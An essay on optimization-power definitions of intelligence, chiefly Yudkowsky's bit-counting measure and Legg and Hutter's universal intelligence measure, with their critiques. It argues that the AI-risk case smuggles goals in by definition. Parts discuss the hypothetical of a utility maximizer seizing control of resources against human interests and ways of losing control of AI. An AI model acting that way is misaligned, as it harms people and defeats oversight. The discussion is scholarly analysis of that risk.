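# Optimization-power definitions of intelligence and the preference ordering they assume

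## Defining intelligence by what a system achieves

An optimization-power definition of intelligence rates a system by how well it brings about outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. A chess program rates well because it wins from many different positions, regardless of how it works internally. The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 proposed measuring how small a region of the possible outcomes a system can hit. As he wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power*, this measure is relative to a preference ordering, so nobody can compute it until someone specifies which outcomes count as better.

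Critics object that this makes every intelligent system a pursuer of goals merely by definition. The objection matters because a well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous relies on the same definition, and that argument should rest on facts about machines rather than on how a word is used.

### Why results and not inner workings

No definition of intelligence has won general agreement, and Chen (2026) still starts from that problem in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions. The eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies refer to learning, reasoning, understanding and adapting, but none mentions a goal. Ten of the eighteen from AI researchers mention goals or ends. Legg and Hutter took success at some goal to be one of the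 collection's common features, and arrived at a definition that the field has repeated ever since: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts.) They also conceded that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, adopted that sentence as a working definition in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) and called it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. His reasons are mostly practical. People can measure a machine's performance without first settling whether it relies on consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else. They also usually care most about performance, such as whether a machine will do a job well enough to replace the worker, or improve its own abilities without human help. The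 definition also applies to very different systems. Muehlhauser follows the engineer James Albus in requiring a definition to cover everything from an insect to Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and abstract thinking. They point out that capacities humans lack might produce the same effect. A checklist of human mental faculties would miss those capacities.

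Raw power to get results is an obviously flawed measure of intelligence because money can buy it. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an e-book chapter on the same definition, gives the example of Bill Gates handing someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can then achieve far more goals but is no cleverer. So Muehlhauser suggested dividing optimization power by the resources a system uses, which gives what Yudkowsky called "efficient cross-domain optimization". Muehlhauser admitted that this was still imprecise but wasn't very concerned, since engineers made decades of progress on self-driving cars without agreeing whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one.

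The approach is still in use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, uses the term "capabilities" instead of "intelligence". It also defines agency by outward behaviour. A chess AI counts as an agent because it moves reliably towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

However, Legg and Hutter's sentence says only that an agent achieves goals, not whose goals they are. Muehlhauser glosses it as an agent's power "to optimize the world according to its preferences", which makes the ranking the agent's own. An earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, also attributes the goal to the agent, arguing that intelligence has to do with succeeding and that this implies the agent has some kind of objective. That doesn't quite follow, because success implies only a standard of success, which need not be the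 agent's own. For example, a greyhound chasing a lure wins the race by the standard of the people who bet on it.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set that possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is reasonable for a machine that never acts, but it doesn't apply to one that works on whatever problem its user types in. That machine's intelligence is easy to observe, and its goals are the user's.

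### Terms for the dispute

A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from better to worse. In chess, a win ranks above a draw, and a draw above a loss. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which also shows how much better one is than another. Tournament scoring, for example, gives one point for a win, half a point for a draw and none for a loss, so a draw is exactly halfway between the other two. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power needs only the ordering. It measures how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved would be under a baseline, which represents what would happen without any optimization. In chess, the baseline could be a player who picks legal moves at random.

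Capability is what a system can bring about when someone gives it a goal. If a programmer flips one sign in a chess program so that it loses as skilfully as it used to win, the program has the same capability but the opposite goal. Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour is organised around reaching some goal; a missile that follows a swerving aircraft has more of it than a bullet. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) calls goal-directedness "a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI".

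AI developers have not settled whether a system can be capable without being goal-directed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means a system has of acting on the world), each a matter of degree. A chess AI is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing, while a language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not. The paper argues that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, so a designer could try to build an intelligent system without goals. Defining intelligence as steering by one's own preferences makes this proposal a contradiction in terms, which seems a bad reason to reject a design.

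The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs suggest will get it what it wants. Someone who plays chess against a computer and thinks "it wants my bishop, so it will push that pawn" is taking this stance, and will often predict the move correctly without knowing any of the computer's code.

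An attributed ordering is a ranking that an observer ascribes to a system because it helps to describe or predict what the system does. A held ordering is encoded inside the system and causes its behaviour. The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg give a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of mere attribution. People say it is trying to clean the room, but it is following a set of instructions that often results in a clean room. In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes much else in their work but finds this observation reasonable. He agrees that agency and intelligence need to be separated, and thinks this will mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

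A system can hold a preference ordering that someone else chose. A satellite navigation unit, for example, computes and stores a travel time for each route, then uses those times to recommend the fastest. The unit holds this ordering in a thin sense that requires no feelings about the routes, but its manufacturer chose to rank them by travel time.

### The charge in five steps

The critics' target is an argument that runs roughly like this:

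1. Future AI will be very intelligent.
2. Intelligence is the power to steer the world towards what one prefers.
3. So future AI will have preferences that it steers by.
4. Most such preferences conflict with ours.
5. So future AI is dangerous.

Few writers state this so directly, though a passage in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) comes close. It adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and notes that a more intelligent agent has more control over whatever bears on its goals. It adds that the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically win, and warns that if the goals of future AI do not match ours, the AI will probably achieve them at our expense. The passage treats the match between goals as uncertain, but it never argues that the AI will have goals, because the definition already assumes them. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) tabulates goal-based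 definitions of general intelligence and remarks that they imply an underlying form of agency in whatever meets them. He doubts that AI systems act at all, so he sees this as a reason to be suspicious of the definitions.

Step 3 is the claim that future AI will have preferences. It follows from step 2 by substitution, not from examining any machine, so its strength depends on what "prefers" means in step 2.

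If having a preference ordering means only that the system scores well on some ranking, perhaps one an observer picked, then step 3 follows but is nearly trivial, since it would be true of a vacuum cleaner. If it means that the system itself holds the ranking, then step 3 is a substantial claim, but so is step 1, because "future AI will be very intelligent" now includes "future AI will hold preferences of its own". The usual evidence for step 1 is that machines keep getting better at tasks people set them, which shows capability but doesn't by itself show that a machine has a ranking of its own. The argument seems plausible because step 1 is read with the old meaning of "intelligent", but its conclusion depends on the new one.

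### When stipulation becomes a fault

There is nothing wrong with stipulating a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, which makes "raimexes are rational" certain without any research. The definition does not settle whether any raimexes exist. Scientists also use what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which falls between inventing a meaning and reporting one. They replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one that keeps its central uses, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap held that such a replacement can be satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but that it makes no good sense to call it right or wrong. Chen applies Carnap's four tests (similarity to the old use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) to rival definitions of intelligence.

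A definition based on results does reasonably well by those tests. Rankings are also harder to avoid than critics sometimes suggest. Chen favours a definition based on prediction but finds that prediction alone cannot account for behaviour, and so adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which requires a ranking of outcomes as much as optimizing does.

Problems arise when someone treats a stipulated conclusion as a discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, which logicians call conservativeness: a stipulation should not let anyone establish new claims about, for example, the moon. The sentence "future machines will hold preferences of their own" does not contain the word "intelligence", so a decision about how to use that word should not be able to prove it. If the sentence was unproven before the definition and seems proven afterward, someone has applied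 evidence about intelligence in the old sense to intelligence in the new sense.

Yudkowsky has himself made this complaint about other people's arguments. In *Sneaking in Connotations*, he invents the word "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair, and a character, Danny, who infers from the dictionary entry that a passing wiggin must be a criminal. Yudkowsky says that when the conclusion is in the definition, the argument either adds nothing new or begs the question, and it feels like a victory only because it relies on an unstated connotation. In *Arguing “By Definition”*, he counts the use of that phrase outside mathematics among the most alarming signs of a flawed argument he knows.

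His remedy is to ban the disputed word and say what one means, and *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* does this for "intelligence". The chapter tells readers to replace the word with "efficient cross-domain optimization" wherever it appears, and adds that their own preferred definition then makes no difference. With this replacement, the first of the five steps becomes "future AI will be very good at steering the world by its own preferences", and a reader will immediately ask how anybody knows that.

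### What the conflict step needs

Even if someone shows that future systems will have preferences in some sense, step 4, that most such preferences conflict with ours, may require preferences in a stronger sense. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) explains that a full utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on one utility function, has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. For many utility functions, that means more or less everything. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they may still fight over the energy to make them.

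Weaker systems needn't behave this way. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") that reliably tidies a house. It doesn't tend to look for strange new ways to tidy, and it has no internal pressure to become more single-minded. She places it on a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

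A defender of step 4 can reasonably reply that the definition requires optimization across many domains, and a bundle of household reflexes would fail outside the house. High scores therefore rule out the crudest machines, but they don't obviously rule out a system that is good at achieving nearly any goal people give it and has no standing goal when nobody gives it one. Such a system would come into conflict with humanity mainly through what people asked it to do.

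The five-step charge is easy to confuse with a related objection. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses: a general, human-like sense in the claim that AI will escape our control, and a merely instrumental sense in the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Their objection is about whether a smart enough machine would reconsider its goals, while the five-step charge is about whether the machine had goals in the first place.

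None of this refutes the case for AI risk, because the case doesn't have to depend on the definition. When Grace sets out the case, she treats goal-directedness as a separate premise and gives three reasons to expect it: goal-directed systems are useful, so people will pay for them; training may produce them without anyone intending it; and a system with some goal-directedness may have reason to become more consistent. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims. Grace doubts that all three concern the same kind of goal-directedness, or the kind that would make most goals deadly.

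So for each definition, measure and experiment in this dispute, we need to ask where the preference ordering comes from and what would show that the system holds it. The ordering could come from a designer, an examiner, the training process, or an observer's guess after the fact.

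## Yudkowsky's 2008 measure of optimization power

Yudkowsky set out his measure in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His opening example was a Toyota Corolla, which he estimated to contain roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms gives something that isn't a car. Even most of the arrangements that drive would suit the owner less well, since shuffling the parts of the air conditioner nearly always leaves the car without air conditioning. The Corolla isn't optimal, because faster and safer cars are possible, but its designers still had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how small that fraction was.

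### The formula

The calculation needs a space of possible outcomes, a baseline that gives each outcome a weight, and a preference ordering. In the simplest case all the outcomes have equal weight. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as what actually happened, divides by the total, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

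Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

Suppose a fairground wheel with eight equal sectors, numbered 1 to 8, stops at 7. If higher numbers are better, two of the eight sectors (7 and 8) are at least as good as the result, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. If lower numbers are better, seven sectors are at least as good, and the score is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. If 7 is better than every other number, only one sector is at least as good, and the score is 3 bits, the maximum for this wheel.

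The wheel did the same thing each time, and nothing about its motion favours one of these scores over the others, so the event has no score until someone supplies an ordering. Any event can also get the maximum score under an ordering that ranks its outcome above all others. If the wheel had stopped at 3, for example, someone could have ranked 3 first.

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the wheel is worn and stops at 7 or 8 half the time when left alone. If higher numbers are better, stopping at 7 now scores only 1 bit. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains the score as how surprised an observer would be to see a result that good if no optimization were happening. Yudkowsky concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence that something is optimizing.

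Small scores are weak evidence of optimization, though. Only the worst outcome scores zero, so a fair wheel that nobody touches still averages about 1.1 bits. A commenter on the post pointed out that a fairly high score can even be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that none is present, although luck alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

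### The asteroid, the tiger and evolution

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he builds up this definition from the power to steer, then adds breadth and efficiency.

Yudkowsky uses an asteroid as an example of something that doesn't steer. A large one hitting Earth would do enormous damage, but if people spot it early enough, a can of black paint could be enough to deflect it, and the asteroid won't correct its course. A tiger will adjust to what its prey does, following if the prey dodges and waiting underneath if it climbs a tree.

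The formula doesn't measure whether a process tends to reach the same end when something interferes. The asteroid has no such tendency, but with an ordering that ranks a ruined Earth first and a baseline of random orbits, a direct hit would score a great many bits. A single outcome can't show whether a process has this tendency. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments under *Optimization*, where he wrote that he would only call something an optimization process if it achieved the same goal on different occasions and from different starting points. So the formula should be applied only to processes that have already passed this test.

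The tiger can steer outcomes, but only in a narrow domain. A person can beat it by coming back with poisoned meat, which its evolution did not prepare it for. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was even narrower than the tiger. Kasparov could have won by kicking the computer off the table if the rules had allowed it, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this.

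Natural selection can solve a wide range of design problems, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it is inefficient, because it tests designs by producing millions of organisms, some of which reproduce more than others. Human engineers can reject whole classes of designs without building any, which is why Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards even though nobody could yet build a butterfly.

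Yudkowsky didn't insist on the definition. In 2013 he compared it to an early scientist's answer that fire is the release of phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off). Such a definition is part of a theory of fire, and someone asking why fire is hot would do better to define fire by pointing at flames. He also wrote that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". The five-step argument breaks this rule about stipulation.

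### Implicit and explicit orderings

*Optimization* ranks outcomes by the optimization process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering". Deep Blue's ordering is explicit, because its program labels some positions as wins. Natural selection's ordering is implicit. DNA sequences that are good at getting copied become common. A biologist can rank sequences by fitness and find that the existing ones rank extraordinarily high, but nothing in natural selection stores that ranking. Yudkowsky told a commenter that he wrote "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers" partly to cover natural selection.

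Deep Blue contains a preference ordering that its programmers chose, while natural selection has only an ordering that observers attribute to it. The formula applies to both in the same way. A score requires some ranking of outcomes, but that ranking need not exist inside the process being measured.

A score also does not imply that the ranking is stable. A device that steers the wheel to 7 today and to 2 tomorrow can score 3 bits on both days if each day has its own ordering. The ranking need not cover the wider world either. Deep Blue's ranking covered only positions on a chessboard, so it did not include being switched off.

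Requiring breadth doesn't change this, since a system that takes its goals from its users can be broad too. In 2008 a reader described such a system to Yudkowsky, a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a near-optimal plan. The reader would have called it intelligent, though it doesn't steer the future towards any particular target. Yudkowsky's 2013 definition fits this machine better than his 2008 posts, which refer to the process's own ordering. In 2013 he defined optimization power as the ability to steer towards outcomes that rank high in "a preference ordering", without specifying whose.

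So the definition, at least in its 2013 form, doesn't support the inference that a very intelligent system has preferences of its own. Natural selection has immense optimization power but no preferences of its own in the sense that inference requires. Yudkowsky nonetheless thought the notion of optimization power was sufficient for discussing AI's dangers.

The definition does exclude some processes. In evolution, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. Yudkowsky says that nobody can interpret such a process as optimizing while it cycles. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because each variant has exactly one other variant ranked above it. Each therefore scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, and the population can cycle forever without raising its score.

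Whether a series of choices counts as a cycle depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. A commenter imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner's choices cycle, but they make sense if one ranks whole days instead of single choices. *Optimization* allows for this by exempting cycles whose intermediate states are valuable in themselves. An observer who can redescribe the outcomes freely can nearly always find some ordering that fits, so Yudkowsky also required the ordering to make the system's behaviour shorter to describe.

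### Easy problems with high scores

Shane Legg, co-author of the Legg-Hutter definition, objected in the comments that the score doesn't track how hard a problem is. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the ground slopes towards it from everywhere, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point nearest to the centre of a space. Adding dimensions can make the space arbitrarily large, which raises the score without making the problem harder. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could earn a massive score, and that nobody would call it a powerful mind.

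The wheel has the same problem. Adding eight sectors numbered from 0 down to −7 raises the score for stopping at 7 from 2 bits to 3. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed a starker case in 2012. A program has to print a non-negative whole number, and smaller is better, so it prints 0. Printing 0 scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten-digit numbers, and about 66 bits if it can handle twenty-digit numbers.

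In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Toby compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with that of outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, so it scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so the second task scores lower, even though it is much harder.

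Yudkowsky replied that these critics were measuring how much effort a task seems to take. Someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find ten million identical bits harder to produce than a song. The task looks easy because a person immediately thinks of a short program that does it, and Yudkowsky would assess the ease of finding that program separately. Likewise, after one great effort, Deep Blue's programmers could win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to search for good moves in every game. On this view, difficulty is how much effort a solution seems to require, optimization power is how small the target is, and intelligence is how efficiently the system uses its resources to hit it.

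The reply is consistent, but it gives up much of the measure's original purpose. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a figure that ranks a trivial loop above a composer doesn't do that. The measure works better for comparing two results on the same problem, because the size of the space then cancels out. Stopping at 8 scores exactly 1 bit more than stopping at 7 on both the eight-sector wheel and the sixteen-sector wheel.

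*Towards Measures of Optimisation* partly fixes the problem by replacing counting with a default probability distribution as the baseline. If the wheel, left alone, never stops at the new sectors, those sectors have probability zero, and stopping at 7 is worth 2 bits again.

This replaces the problem of size with that of choosing a baseline, which is not easy either. A reader of the post observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The default distribution has to reflect that difference, so someone has to know how hard an outcome is to reach before they can use the measure to find out. Armstrong had found a deeper difficulty, which is that if an outcome is a state of the whole world, it includes whether the system exists. A tidy room is then a different outcome depending on whether the world contains a cleaning robot, and somebody has to decide which differences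 to ignore.

The formula also doesn't include the number of attempts. Tim Tyler, another commenter, complained that exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn, would usually win if nobody counted the time and evaluations it used. A contraption that respins the wheel until it gets an 8 always scores 3 bits, however many spins it takes.

This argument resumed under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where a defender of the measure replied that it counts only what a system achieves. A program that needs ten years to finish gets no credit if somebody destroys it after one. The critic largely conceded, but maintained that the time limit must be stated, because exhaustive search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. That seems right, because the score depends on the program's hardware and deadline as well as its algorithm.

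A further comment there compared subtraction with the problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. The measure then gives both solvers the same score, even though a pocket calculator can subtract and nobody knows an efficient method that solves every logical formula.

### Wealth and the division by resources

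In a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel thinks power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and only weakly on the kind of ability needed to invent a steam engine.

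Yudkowsky's answer was to divide optimization power by resources, which in Stalin's case would include a state. He gave a similar answer to a commenter who said that, under this definition, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, but that if he could still bend the world to his wishes, he must be very intelligent.

Hanson said that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He suggested a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input separately. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky agreed that his division was naive and called it "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives them the same rating, but he thought the second was probably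 much better designed.

The problem is that bits are a logarithmic measure, while resources are counted linearly. A blind search has to double its attempts to gain each additional bit, so going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many attempts, whereas the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources. That leaves many pairs of minds unranked. He resisted Hanson's alternative because economists usually value inputs and outputs at market prices, and someone has to set those prices. He also wanted to observe a system's intelligence and its utility function "without starting out assuming them". Dividing optimization power by resources doesn't help with that, because optimization power still depends on a preference ordering.

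### How much better one outcome is than another

*How to measure optimisation power* raises a different objection, that the score measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. Armstrong imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and writes that such an AI "is not one to fear".

Commenters answered that this was due to the problem, not to a fault in the AI or the measure. If half of all possible solutions achieve 99 per cent of the maximum value, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add very little.

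The sizes of the gaps matter more when outcomes are uncertain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rates an action by the average score of the outcomes it might produce. Suppose one device always stops the wheel at 7, which scores 2 bits. Another stops it at 8 three times in four and at 1 otherwise, which averages 2.25 bits. If 8 pays £100, 7 pays £99 and 1 pays nothing, the first device earns £99 a spin and the second averages £75, even though the second has the higher score. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* had already said that judging a mind by uncertain results requires a utility function, not just an ordering, and suggested counting how many possible plans have at least as high an expected utility as the chosen one.

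Putting utilities into the formula itself is awkward because they have no natural zero or unit, much as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. Alex Altair, who tried to formalize Yudkowsky's idea in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), had this problem when he defined optimization by the rate at which utility changes. A rise in utility from 4 to 6 is an increase of 50 per cent. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change the preferences, but it makes the same improvement an increase of less than 2 per cent.

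*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid the problem by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It then finds the share of the default expected utility above that minimum that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. If each sector of the wheel is worth its own number, the sectors are worth 0 to 7 more than the worst, which adds up to 28. Sectors 7 and 8 contribute 13 of this, so stopping at 7 scores −log₂(13/28), or about 1.1 bits.

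A flaw of this score is that it depends on outcomes that never happen. Adding a ninth outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of zero raises the score for stopping at 7 to almost 2 bits. The post rejects the variant because of this sensitivity. It describes the effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low, but the arithmetic pushes it up towards the original, unweighted score.

The post also considers an idea from the researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to convert a utility function into a probability distribution that makes better outcomes exponentially more likely. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe what happens, using a code designed for that distribution. Each bit saved equals one unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the score without changing anyone's preferences, and bits therefore don't provide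 the natural unit they seem to.

The same researchers later proved that the difficulty is general. They wanted a score that varies smoothly, doesn't depend on the zero or unit chosen for utility, is zero when expected utility stays the same, and goes up whenever expected utility does. They also wanted a gamble's score to be the average of the scores of its possible results. Any measure with all these properties is expected utility on some scale. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the averaging requirement. His score is the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would make expected utility at least as high as the system made it.

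### Doing without a supplied ordering

Even with these repairs, someone must still supply a preference ordering. A default distribution only improves the baseline, and dividing by resources only adjusts the result. The versions based on utility also require someone to specify how much better one outcome is than another.

A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* suggested testing a system against every possible goal and keeping its highest score, but recognized that everything would then turn out to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics and to achieve it perfectly. On the wheel, every sector would score 3 bits.

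Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) takes the target from the system's behaviour instead. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of configurations, even when disturbed along the way. The definition therefore requires resistance to disturbance, which the asteroid lacked. The system includes both the optimizer and what it optimizes, such as a team of builders and the house. An observer only needs to identify where the system keeps ending up, without saying which outcomes are good.

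Flint's approach removes the need to supply an ordering beforehand, but the ordering it yields need not reflect a preference. A marble in a bowl fits Flint's description because it rolls to the bottom from wherever someone releases it, and rolls back after a nudge. An ordering that ranks the bottom of the bowl first correctly summarises the marble's behaviour, but it is not evidence that the marble has a preference. Using the same behaviour to grade the system also risks circularity, because a system tends to score well against a standard derived from its own behaviour. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noticed this problem when discussing a ball that rolls into holes on a hillside.

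The research group Dovetail keeps the preference ordering in its definition of optimization. Its *Order-theoretic optimization* bases the definition on order theory, the mathematical study of rankings, and the group hopes to prove theorems that apply to many kinds of AI system. A companion page, *Defining optimization*, lists finding an exact definition among the group's core research problems. Dovetail also wants practical methods for calculating a system's target, which would let researchers discover the target by measurement instead of having to assume it first.

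## Legg and Hutter's measure, in which the examiner sets the goal

Yudkowsky's formula cannot produce a score until somebody supplies a preference ordering for the system. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure avoids this by making the ordering part of the test. It rates an agent by its expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

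### The formula

In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player who keeps count can learn to do better.

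The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is:

Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum by giving unlimited reward.

K is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because preferring simple hypotheses is part of reasoning intelligently. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated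 formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

Adding up an agent's scores across many environments reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and an agent that reasons this way will do better on average.

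The sum also favours breadth. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have brought the highest rewards after each observation, and usually repeats them, scores higher. Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter don't divide by the resources an agent uses. They point out that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

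Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and left a practical test for later.

### Serving any goal and having one

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, and doesn't work well even with a dog. So they used reward, much as an animal trainer uses treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", which determines what earns reward. An examiner who starts rewarding wrong guesses in the coin game reverses the goal without changing the player.

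Legg and Hutter knew that placing the goal in the environment was a simplification. When a person touches something hot, the pain that marks the event as bad arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter wrote that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. They made this system part of the environment for convenience. They also didn't want to give the agent complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum. Where they put the goal is therefore a modelling choice and isn't evidence about where real systems get their goals.

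A high score is evidence that the system pursues whatever goal the examiner sets well, but it does not establish that the system has a constant goal that it pursues regardless of the examiner's choice. A taxi driver can be able to reach any address in the city without wanting to go to any of them, and a language model that takes a new task from each prompt may likewise have no goal of its own.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten deliveries, each to either the north bay or the south bay, while people keep moving the shelves in its way. In one environment each delivery to the north bay earns 0.1 and deliveries to the south bay earn nothing. In the other environment only the south bay pays. Consider four robots:

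- The adapting robot starts with the north bay, stays with a bay that pays and leaves one that doesn't.
- The always-north robot finds a way around the shelves to the north bay every time.
- The random robot picks a bay by chance for each delivery.
- The reward-avoiding robot starts with the north bay, leaves a bay that pays and stays with one that doesn't.

| Robot | Reward when north pays | Reward when south pays | Total |
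|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Always-north | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random (on average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward-avoiding | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the two environments have equal weight, the adapting robot easily gets the highest total. The always-north robot reaches the same bay despite the obstacles and regardless of the reward, so its behaviour most suggests a goal of its own, but its total is no better than the random robot's.

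The two robots would also be easy to tell apart if neither bay gave a reward. The always-north robot would keep going north, while the adapting robot would alternate between the bays, yet both would score zero. Environments where an agent's actions make no difference to its reward are a natural place to look for the agent's own goals, but the formula gives every agent the same score there.

Some systems with high scores, including the adapting robot, may have reward as a constant goal, just as the taxi driver may want the fare, but the score can't show whether they do. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a related result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. If rewards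 in the distant future count for little, a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves in a table. The table need contain only moves, although whoever compiled it would have needed to know which outcomes were better.

### Agents that seek punishment

The reward-avoiding robot scores lowest, although its behaviour depends on reward just as much as the adapting robot's does. Leike and Hutter observe that the lowest possible score on the full measure also belongs to an agent that minimizes expected reward, which they call AIXI's "twin sister". Scoring that badly is as hard as scoring very well, because inverting the rewards turns one task into the other.

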